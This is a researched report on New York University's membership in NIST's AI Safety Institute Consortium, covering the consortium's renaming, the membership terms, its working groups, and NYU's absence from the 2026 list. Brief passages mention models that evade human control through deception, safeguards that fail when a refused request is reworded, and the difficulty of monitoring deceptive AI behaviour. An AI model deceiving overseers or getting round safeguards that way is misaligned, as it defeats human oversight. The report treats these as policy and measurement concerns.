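# New York University's membership in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

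## The consortium and NYU's place on its membership lists

New York University (NYU) was a founding member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that the US government convened in February 2024 to work on ways of measuring and testing artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, runs the consortium and publishes its membership list. "New York University" appears on the founding list NIST issued on 7 February 2024 but not on the version updated on 20 October 2026, by which time the group had become the NIST AI Consortium.

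### Founding and growth

The consortium began as part of NIST's response to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In its call for members three days later, NIST (2023) listed some of the work the order required: guidance on managing the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-generated content, benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do, and environments for testing them. NIST expected to "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" for all of this, and it used the consortium for that engagement. The consortium belonged to the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that the government had announced on 1 November at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom.

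Organisations that wanted to join sent NIST a letter of interest. According to NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the letter had to state the organisation's intended role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The notice listed 17 areas of expertise to choose from, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to test it), fairness, psychometrics and economic analysis. NIST selected organisations from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Each selected organisation then had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with NIST (called the membership agreement in this report), although NIST could make other arrangements for bodies legally barred from signing one.

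Under these rules, NYU would have had to apply for its place on the founding list and offer something specific, so the place was not an honour from NIST. The list does not show what NYU offered.

NIST received more than 600 letters in response to its call for members. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) give the period for these as 2 November 2024 to 15 January 2024. The opening year is an obvious misprint, and would put the call nine months after the consortium's launch. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* gives the correct opening date, 2 November 2023.

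Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch on 8 February 2024. NIST said it had "more than 200" members and described it as the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams to that date. The founding list has 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. Besides universities, it includes the main American AI developers, banks, hospitals, law firms, civil-society groups and two state governments.

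Membership grew during 2024. UNC Charlotte (2024) announced in October that it had joined, and by the consortium's first in-person meeting in December it had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members were then working in five areas, and NIST had closed the consortium to new applicants but planned to reopen it in 2025. In a May 2026 notice, NIST (2026) gave a lower figure for the original consortium, "more than 280" organisations, without explaining the difference.

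### The new name

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The consortium kept its old name for about another year, until 29 May 2026, when NIST announced its present name, a new call for members and a reorganisation into six task groups, one of them carried over from the earlier consortium. NIST said the group's goals had expanded. Some earlier work would continue, but the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of AI technology developed in the United States. NIST cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

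Reporters paid more attention to the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name. MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members* (2026) noted in its headline that NIST was "dropping 'safety' from title", and MeriTalk pointed out that the same word had been removed from the institute's name a year earlier. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treated both changes as parts of one policy. It added that this was the first news of the consortium in some time and that NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

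NIST's documents support the press reading as far as stated aims go. In the 2023 notice, NIST wrote that the consortium would find techniques and metrics that "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice has almost the same sentence, but the aim is now to "promote the development and use of AI". NIST also changed the areas of expertise it asks for. The application page, as updated in October 2026, omits seven of the original 17 areas: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, socio-technical methods, and the interaction of people with AI. It adds security vulnerabilities, and it uses "super intelligence" where NIST used to write "AI".

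The consortium's work changed less than its vocabulary. The group that NIST carried over deals with chemical and biological security, and another of the six groups assesses the risks and impacts of AI. The October 2026 list includes several organisations that work mainly on AI safety, among them the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR.

### NYU's entry beside those of other universities

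The 2024 entry gave only the name "New York University", without a school, department or research centre. Some other universities named specific units. Stanford's entry listed three, including its Institute for Human-Centered AI, and Purdue's listed its Governance and Responsible AI Lab. American University entered through its business school and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology through Lincoln Laboratory.

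Still, it was more common for a university to be listed by name alone. About twenty other universities and colleges were listed this way, including Cornell, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Princeton, and it does not mean that the whole institution took part. The University of Pittsburgh was one of them, yet its *Pitt Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* (2024) presented the member as its School of Computing and Information. The University of Southern California was also listed by name alone, but its engineering school, USC Viterbi (2024), made the announcement. NYU's entry is equally compatible with a commitment by the central administration and with the interest of a single laboratory.

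NYU's entry also lacks the label "Provisional Member", which NIST gave to five organisations on the founding list, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. NIST does not define the term there, but it presumably means that these five had something left to complete and NYU did not. The labels are not a complete record of members' status in February 2024, however. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined as a provisional member on 8 February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, but it is not on the founding list from the day before.

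NYU no longer appears under N on the October 2026 list, where the entries run from the National Fair Housing Alliance to NVIDIA and still include the New York Public Library. NIST lists some universities under the name of a unit or a legal entity (Indiana University is now under T, as "Trustees of Indiana University"), so NYU could appear under another letter, but no entry on the list names NYU or any of its parts.

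NYU is one of eight founding academic members missing from the list. The table compares the two lists by institution, counting each university once, even if it has several entries.

| Position on the two lists | Academic institutions |
|---|---|
| On the 2024 list only (8) | American University; Atlanta University Center Consortium; New York University; Princeton; Scripps College; Stanford; University of Pittsburgh; University of Southern California |
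| On both lists (28) | Albany; Baylor College of Medicine; Buffalo; Capitol Technology; Carnegie Mellon; Cornell; Drexel; Duke; Duquesne; Emory; George Mason; Georgetown; Georgia Tech; Indiana; Iowa State; Johns Hopkins; Maryland; Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Notre Dame; Ohio State; Oklahoma; Purdue; Rice; South Carolina; Syracuse; Texas A&M; Texas at San Antonio; Wichita State |
| On the 2026 list only (13) | California at Berkeley; Genoa; George Washington; Illinois Urbana-Champaign; Mississippi; North Carolina at Charlotte; Northeastern; Pennsylvania; Queen Mary University of London; South Dakota; Texas at Austin; Virginia; Virginia Tech |

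At least three of the other seven absentees had publicly welcomed their membership. Pittsburgh and Southern California did so in February 2024, and the AUC Data Science Initiative did so for the Atlanta University Center, a hub for historically Black colleges. No comparable announcement from NYU has come to light. The Charlotte and Illinois memberships date from 2024, so not every newcomer joined when the name changed.

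Turnover was heavier outside the universities. About 90 of the 225 founding entries, or two in five, have no counterpart on the October 2026 list, compared with eight of the 36 academic institutions among them. The list has shrunk from more than 290 members in December 2024 to 190 entries, some of them duplicates. At least 100 members therefore left in under two years, and more if any current members joined during 2026. NYU's disappearance was part of this contraction, though most founding universities remained on the list.

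NYU's name could have been removed at any time in the 32 months between the two lists. NIST's web page shows only the date it was created and the date of its latest update, 20 October 2026. That update is weak evidence of when the name was removed, because NIST also revised the consortium's application page that day and may have been making several pages consistent.

### Why the name may be missing

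NIST gives no reason on the list for any organisation's absence. An unsigned amendment is one plausible cause. Existing members did not have to reapply when the consortium changed its name, but NIST's news release said that they "must sign an amendment" accepting the changes. The formal notice said only that members "may be asked" to sign. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements by the end of July 2026. If NIST then listed only the organisations that had signed, it would have dropped any university that had not.

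The size of the contraction fits this account, since every original member with an active agreement faced the same paperwork in the same summer. Some 2026 entries also fit it, such as "Anthropic / Anthropic PBC" and "Trustees of Indiana University", which look like names taken from contracts. But NIST does not state that a signed amendment is required to appear on the list, so this is an inference.

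An organisation's signature could be missing for administrative reasons rather than reluctance. NIST told members not to sign a draft that named the wrong principal investigator, the person who leads a member's research contribution under the agreement. It told them to request a corrected draft, which it would issue after verifying the new name. The signer also needed the authority to bind the organisation legally. At a large university, a professor's departure or a slow contracts office could delay signing for months.

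NYU may also have had no active agreement left to amend. NIST's phrase "all original Consortium Members with active CRADAs" suggests that some original members no longer had one. The consortium had long been quiet, and NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, so an agreement could have ended without outsiders noticing. It is less likely that NYU never completed an agreement, since NIST marked other members as provisional but not NYU, though only a signed copy would rule this out.

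NIST may also not have finished updating the list by October. Twelve weeks earlier, at the end of July, it was still in the middle of what it called the "current round of amendments". The October list shows signs of haste. Duquesne, Albany and Buffalo each appear more than once, and the separate 2024 entries for Kaiser Permanente and the accounting firm KPMG seem to have been merged into "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)". A clerical slip could explain one missing university, but it is a poor explanation for eight. An unfinished update could explain all eight, in which case NYU may yet reappear.

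Finally, NYU may have withdrawn. The change in the consortium's aims would have been a motive, particularly for researchers who had joined to work on fairness or safety. But there is little sign that this explains the absences in general. Accenture, Bank of America, Visa and the chipmaker AMD are also gone from the list, and a turn towards innovation and adoption is not an obvious reason for any of them to leave. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI have stayed. NYU could still have had its own reasons, and could have acted on them by declining to sign the amendment, but its absence from the list does not show that it chose to leave.

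## What members agreed to do and what the working groups produced

NIST's reference copy of the consortium membership agreement, from December 2023, requires each member to pay $1,000 a year and make an intellectual contribution to the research. This copy is a template, and no version signed by NYU has been found. NYU presumably accepted the same general terms, but the details specific to its membership, including the names of its researchers, are unknown.

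### The terms of membership

Even if all of the roughly 290 members had paid, their fees would have totalled only about $290,000 a year, so NIST evidently wanted expertise more than money. Each member had to name a principal investigator and a project team. NIST expected each member to join at least one working group and had the final say over assignments. Some members joined several groups. The LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, reported that people from its generative AI communities had joined all five.

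Under the rules NIST published in July 2026, the agreement must name everyone who contributes, including people who only assist with the research and never deal with NIST or other members. Someone who joins a team later cannot contribute until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment. If NIST applied the same rule in 2024, NYU's signed agreement would name every NYU researcher who officially took part.

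NIST does not pay members. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under this type of agreement, but not funds. NYU would therefore have had to pay for its researchers' time from other sources.

Members agree to withhold their results until NIST publishes the collective results, which probably mattered more to a university than the fee. An academic could have worked for the consortium for months with nothing to publish, and if NIST never published the collective results, the work might have left no public trace. The lack of a publication is therefore weak evidence that a member did nothing.

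The rule also fits poorly with the promise in NIST's original FAQs that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". NIST is more guarded on the application page, where it says it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, but does not offer the list to the public.

The template dedicates inventions to the public domain, so anyone may use them without a licence. Under an ordinary agreement of this type, the outside partner can usually obtain an exclusive licence to inventions from the joint work. Consortium members gave up that option, and a university could not expect patent income from what its researchers invented in the consortium's work.

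Membership was also separate from the arrangements that give NIST access to unreleased AI models. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) attributed that access to memoranda of understanding, including some with leading AI developers. It grouped the consortium instead with individual research agreements with organisations such as METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon, which gave NIST access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. NYU's membership is therefore not evidence that it tested unreleased models for the government.

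The agreement can end on thirty days' notice, or immediately if a member does not sign an amendment. The second provision makes it more likely that NYU is missing from the 2026 list because of unsigned paperwork. In its March 2026 slides, NIST still counted more than 290 organisations under the agreement. If that figure was current, membership fell in the same months as the amendments, which also supports this explanation. But NIST may have repeated its total from December 2024.

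### The five working groups

NIST took the working groups' tasks from the 2023 executive order. In June 2024 Tabassi, the agency's chief AI adviser, said the groups were there to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order (*AI Innovation Lab*, 2024). The order set a deadline of 26 July 2024 for much of this work, less than six months after the consortium's launch.

The first group worked on risk management for generative AI. NIST already had a general AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and the order called for a companion to it on generative AI. NIST also wanted the consortium to help make the framework usable in practice.

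The second group covered synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, text, audio or video. The order called for standards and techniques to track where content came from, and to detect and label synthetic material. NIST's summary of the assignment also includes preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and testing the software used for all these purposes.

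The third group, on capability evaluations, was to help create guidance and benchmarks for finding out what AI systems can do. The order called for a focus on capabilities that could cause harm, such as those relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The fourth working group was to write guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their systems, especially dual-use foundation models. The order used this term for powerful general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), that could pose serious security risks. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.

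The fifth group, on safety and security, dealt with guidelines for assessing and managing the risks of the same models. It must have overlapped with the fourth, since the order sets out both tasks in one paragraph and includes risk-management guidelines in the work on red-teaming.

The last three groups worked on problems that had no settled methods. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, describes several of the difficulties. A benchmark that is easy to run may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic testing does not confirm. Realistic testing may itself be dangerous or unethical, because it can mean trying to make a hazardous substance. The expertise needed to judge chemical and biological risks is scarce, and those who have it may guard it closely. Safeguards are also brittle, since a model that refuses a harmful request will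 often comply once someone rewords it.

NIST saw a role for academics in developing new safeguards and better ways to measure misuse risk. NYU could plausibly have contributed to any of the five working groups, but which it joined is unknown.

### The first in-person meeting

Members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland, to review the year's work and discuss priorities for 2025. NIST's account describes three of the topics they presented.

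One was a template for organisations to voluntarily report data and analysis about how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was based on the companion to the Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published that July. Members presented findings on how such reporting could work, which suggests that they had done more than discuss the idea.

The work on chemical and biological misuse was at an earlier stage, and seems closer to a research agenda than a finished test. Members had identified "paths to advance the science" of judging whether foundation models could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. Their conclusions covered what a model can do, who might misuse it and how, and methods for testing it.

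Members also assessed safeguards against deliberate misuse, including the protection of models "deployed as a service", which people use over the internet while the developer keeps control of the model. NIST again referred to "challenges and next steps".

In its account, NIST does not name the authors, presenters or contributing organisations for any of this work. It describes the three topics as examples, so members may have presented others. The account is evidence that the consortium had produced some work in its first ten months, but not that any particular university contributed.

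Six weeks later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order from which the working groups had taken their tasks, but the consortium did not stop work immediately. NIST held a workshop with it that spring, which led to the clearest credit the consortium has received in a NIST publication.

### Publications with and without a credit

The credit appears in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to keep checking AI systems once they are in use. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in April and May 2025, two with outside organisations and federal agencies and then a larger one with the consortium. The report also draws on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring, which range from checking that a system still works as intended to tracking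 its large-scale effects on people. The report describes gaps, practical barriers and open questions for each kind, including a lack of shared information about incidents and the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

The consortium supplied expert opinion. All eight authors worked at NIST, and they thank about 200 outside experts from all three workshops as a group, without saying how many belonged to the consortium or which members sent them. Rao and colleagues also thank two people for helping to moderate the consortium's breakout groups. Their report is good evidence that the consortium met in spring 2025, but it doesn't show which members attended.

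NIST produced its main documents under the executive order in different ways. The most important, the companion on generative AI, covered the same subject as the consortium's first working group. Yet in the published *Generative AI Profile* (2024), NIST credits its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online forum, and mentions the consortium only as a body it had set up. The two groups' similar names make them easy to confuse. The public group began in June 2023, eight months before the consortium's launch, and did not require a membership agreement. NIST had released a draft of the companion for comment by April 2024, about two months after the launch.

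*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) has a similar history. NIST planned to base the draft on the public group's work and on responses to a request for information. In the acknowledgements, NIST thanks "the community" and its own staff and guest researchers, but does not name the consortium. At least one member, the World Privacy Forum, gave its views through the public comment process. Its *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* describes its comments on the public draft, including a request that tools and metrics developed under the consortium be reliable and fit for purpose.

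Members' contribution to the misuse-risk guideline is less certain. The second draft, from January 2025, names only the US AI Safety Institute as its author, and its introduction does not mention the consortium. But it has a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse, and members had presented on that subject only a month earlier, so their ideas may have reached the institute's staff. Writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, Abbate and Lekas urged the institute to have the consortium help "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft" before finalising it. This suggests they thought the consortium had played a small part, but they were also arguing for a slower process and may not have known what members were doing in private.

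Consortium members may still have influenced the uncredited documents. They could comment like anyone else, and some probably also belonged to the public group. But it would be a mistake to list the *Generative AI Profile* or the synthetic content report among the consortium's products, or to infer from NYU's membership that NYU helped write them.

### The six task groups of 2026

When NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026, it replaced the five working groups with six task groups, whose work it described in its announcement. Several of the task groups continue programmes that NIST had already begun.

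| Task group | Assigned work | Connection with earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Tools for determining whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use | NIST had released an outline by March 2026 |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Supports ARIA, a NIST assessment programme announced in May 2024 |
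| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifying and ranking the gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of AI evaluation | Similar in approach to the 2025 monitoring workshops |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models | Joint work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency |
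| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | NIST had released an outline on documenting datasets and models by March 2026 |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing new approaches to measurement and evaluation in this field | Restarted from the earlier consortium |

A "zero draft" is an early but thorough version of a standard. NIST prepares it with interested organisations and then submits it to the private-sector bodies that write standards. The first group therefore has a more definite product than any of the 2024 working groups had, except the one on generative AI risk.

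Evaluation and risk assessment remain as subjects, but red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups. BENGAL covers part of red-teaming, since it deals with attacks on language models. NIST has continued working on synthetic content outside the task groups, and the March 2026 slides describe a programme to help forensic examiners assess deepfakes. A member that had joined solely for synthetic content would have found no obvious place in the new structure. Whether this affected NYU depends on which group it had joined.

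Little is publicly known about what the task groups have done. In March 2026 NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans. By early December, no account of a meeting or finished work since the planned August restart had become public. The groups may nonetheless have been active, since NIST reports activities and outcomes to members.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released as a draft for public comment on 24 November 2026, has no known connection with the consortium, though it could easily be mistaken for the consortium's work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extent to which a tool improves what people can do, for instance in making a weapon. The subject is therefore close to that of the chemical and biological group, but this is not enough to list the draft as the group's work.

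### What members may say in public

NIST now also controls what members say about the consortium. The amended agreement gives them one approved statement, which says that the organisation is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI and that NIST does not endorse any product or service used. NIST tells them, "Any further public statements should not be made", and warns that it will act if it learns of any. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any outside publication, such as an opinion article, for clearance.

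The clearance rule could be awkward for a university, whose professors may write about AI policy on their own behalf. NIST does not say whether the rule covers articles that never mention the consortium, and a university's lawyers might well have wanted to settle that before signing the amendment. There is no evidence that NYU raised the question.

Given these limits, silence from current members is uninformative. But the limits do not explain why no NYU announcement from 2024 has been found, since they are part of the 2026 amendment and other universities publicised their membership in 2024.

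## What NYU researchers can be shown to have contributed

No known document credits NYU or anyone working there with a contribution to the consortium. Three NYU researchers spoke at NIST workshops on AI risk in 2021 and 2022, before the consortium existed. NYU researchers have also studied questions that the consortium works on, but their work has no documented link to NIST.

No work within the consortium is credited to NYU researchers, though such work would be the best evidence of what NYU did as a member. Their contributions to NIST by other routes show contact with the agency but not a role in the consortium. Their research on the consortium's questions shows only what NYU could have offered.

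### Credited work within the consortium

NYU's membership agreement should name a principal investigator, but no signed copy is public. NYU's news pages and staff profiles are the next places to look. The obvious candidate is Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who founded the Center for Responsible AI in 2020 and directs it. She teaches at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering and has often advised governments.

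The Center for Responsible AI's brochure lists her work for the United Nations, the US Senate, Canada's accessibility standards and a New York City task force on automated decisions. It does not mention NIST or the consortium. The centre uses the brochure to seek funding and consulting work, so a role with a federal standards agency would have been worth including. But the brochure refers to federal policy shifting "away from regulation", which suggests that it dates from 2025 or later, when the consortium showed little sign of activity.

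NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, a 2026 profile of Stoyanovich, does not mention the consortium either. This omission is less significant because the profile also leaves out her Senate and Canadian work. Another NYU Tandon article describes her as involved in AI governance "on the city, state, and federal levels". Her Senate work could explain the word "federal", so the description is not evidence of a role at NIST. Stoyanovich may have represented NYU in the consortium, but nothing published connects her with it, so naming her as NYU's representative would be speculation.

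### Whether confidentiality explains the silence

The membership agreement required members to withhold their results, which could explain why no NYU findings have appeared, but not why NYU never named a representative, since other universities in the consortium named one.

The University of Pennsylvania gave one of the fullest accounts. *Danaë Metaxa to Represent Penn in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (Pappas, 2024) named Metaxa, a computer scientist who studies bias in systems such as targeted advertising and social media. Metaxa planned to contribute to safety guidelines, benchmark datasets and evaluation methods, drawing on experience of algorithm auditing (testing a system from outside to find out how it treats people). The article mentions a tool Metaxa's group built to audit what real users see online, and studies on auditing AI-written content and AI-based content moderation.

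The University of South Dakota's *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* goes further and lists areas of work. The university's principal investigator, computer science chair KC Santosh, was to work on risk management, synthetic content, red-teaming, and safety and security, which were four of the consortium's five areas.

Texas A&M University's *Making AI Safer* names Nick Duffield, director of its data science institute, as leader of a team from eight parts of the university, including public health and architecture. Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, named Brandon Behlendorf and Eric Stern at Albany on the day the consortium launched. Ohio State University's *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security* names Mike Rayo as principal investigator, and Emory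 University's *Emory joins new U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium to advance responsible AI* (2024) names Joe Sutherland and Anant Madabhushi as leads.

The University of Southern California (USC) is the most useful comparison, because it named its lead even though it seems to have followed NIST's guidance on wording. USC wrote on a web page about its membership that it was collaborating with NIST "to establish a new measurement science" and that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". This is close to the one statement that NIST approved for members under the 2026 amendment, so NIST was probably supplying similar wording under the original agreement. USC Viterbi had announced in February 2024 that Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at its Information Sciences Institute, would lead the university's participation.

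These universities announced people, expertise and plans, but no results. Their announcements are therefore consistent with the confidentiality rule and do not show that any of these universities achieved more in the consortium than NYU did.

They may also be a poor guide to what most members did, since universities that said nothing are harder to find. At least eight of the 36 founding academic institutions publicised their membership: Albany, the Atlanta University Center, the University at Buffalo (*UB joins federal government-led effort to boost AI safety*, 2024), Emory, Ohio State, Pittsburgh, Texas A&M and USC. Pennsylvania and South Dakota are not on the founding list. Some of the other 28 founding institutions may also have publicised their membership, but NYU was not necessarily unusual in staying silent.

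NYU's silence could have an ordinary cause, such as a researcher not telling the press office. But Tandon does publicise work of this kind. It ran an article about Stoyanovich and the roboticist Ludovic Righetti joining the advisory board of a project on AI and peace, run by the UN disarmament office and a Stockholm research institute. The article also covers their opinion pieces, a podcast appearance and a workshop held at Tandon and the UN. If Tandon had led a substantial NYU effort in the consortium, it would probably have announced that too. Its silence is weak evidence about NYU's other schools, any of which could have led such an effort.

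### Contributions to NIST by other routes

NYU's documented contact with NIST on AI took place during the development of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. NIST held three workshops while writing it, and an NYU researcher was on the programme of each. The dates and panels below come from the three workshop agendas and from NIST's speaker biographies for the second and third workshops.

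| Date | NYU speaker | Subject of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2021 | Meredith Broussard | Which characteristics make an AI system trustworthy, and how to measure them |
| 29 March 2022 | Vincent Southerland, assistant professor of clinical law | The framework's "Manage" function: dealing with risks that an organisation has already identified and measured |
| 19 October 2022 | Mona Sloane, research assistant professor at Tandon and senior research scientist at the Center for Responsible AI | Managing AI risk |

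Broussard's panel also included Jack Clark of Anthropic and researchers from Harvard and IBM. Its task was to discuss what trustworthiness requires and where the gaps were. Southerland co-directed NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and studied the use of predictive and surveillance technology in criminal justice. Sloane, a sociologist, was working on inequality in the design of AI. So at least two of the three brought expertise in AI's effects on society, one of the subjects NIST listed when it recruited consortium members in 2023.

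The programmes do not record what the three said or whether NIST used it. All three appeared as individual experts affiliated with NYU, and the last of them spoke almost sixteen months before the consortium launched.

Speaking at a workshop did not reliably lead to membership. Harvard, Clarkson University and the University of California, San Diego, also had speakers on the programmes, and NIST's biographies describe Clarkson's Jeanna Matthews as a NIST faculty fellow. None of the three is on the 2024 or 2026 membership list. The workshops make it plausible that people at NYU knew of NIST's plans and wanted to take part, but they do not show who applied.

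No one at NYU is known to have publicly linked work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to work for the consortium. At USC, Gil made that link when USC Viterbi announced her role. She said that USC was happy to have contributed to the framework and called it a solid foundation for the consortium. USC also appears in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022).

Researchers could also contribute through public comments, but NYU is not on five lists of commenters that NIST has published. One is the 2022 list in which USC appears. Another covers NIST's request for information about its tasks under the 2023 executive order. The other three cover drafts from April 2024: the generative AI companion to the framework, the report on synthetic content and a plan for international work on AI standards. Broussard, Southerland, Sloane and Stoyanovich are not listed as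 individuals either. An NYU researcher could have commented through a professional body or anonymously, as 13 people or groups did in response to the request for information. No list of comments has been found for the draft guideline on misuse risk.

Only six of the 36 founding academic institutions commented under their own names on any of the three 2024 drafts: Georgetown, Johns Hopkins, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Scripps College, Stanford and Syracuse. Pennsylvania, Texas A&M and South Dakota are missing from all five lists, although each had a named lead in the consortium. NYU's absence is therefore not a sign that it was an inactive member.

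### Related research at NYU

A university as large as NYU probably has someone working on almost every subject the consortium has covered. The examples below show what NYU could have offered particular groups. Any connection to the consortium is inferred from the subject alone, so the examples can't be used to identify NYU's representative or working group.

The 2024 group on capability evaluations could have used research by Emily Black, an assistant professor at Tandon. According to NYU Tandon, she described AI systems that summarise job applicants' résumés at a forum on AI. The systems did well on conventional measures of summary accuracy, but Black found bias in which applicants were then selected for interviews. Testing only the summaries would have missed this harm, which arose later in the hiring process.

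This would have been a useful warning for anyone designing benchmarks, but it is less closely related to the group's main assignment, because the executive order emphasised dangerous capabilities. Black's work is closer to that of the 2026 task group on evaluation methods, which has a broader scope.

For the 2024 group on risk management, the nearest match is a study that Sloane led with Stoyanovich as a collaborator. NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich* describes their idea of "contextual transparency" with the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool for finding job candidates. The researchers argued that the tool would work better if recruiters knew exactly how it produced its results. This idea could have helped the group make NIST's framework usable in practice, though the group focused mainly on generative AI and the example is a search tool.

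Stoyanovich's more recent work resembles the standard templates assigned to the 2026 task group on documentation cards. In a February 2026 talk at the UN to officials from national statistical agencies, she proposed machine-readable "nutritional labels" for data, according to NYU Tandon. A label would state where the data came from, how old and how uncertain they are, and the conditions for using them, and it would stay with the data when an AI system reuses them. NIST announced the task group three months later, and there is no sign that either her proposal or the task group drew on the other.
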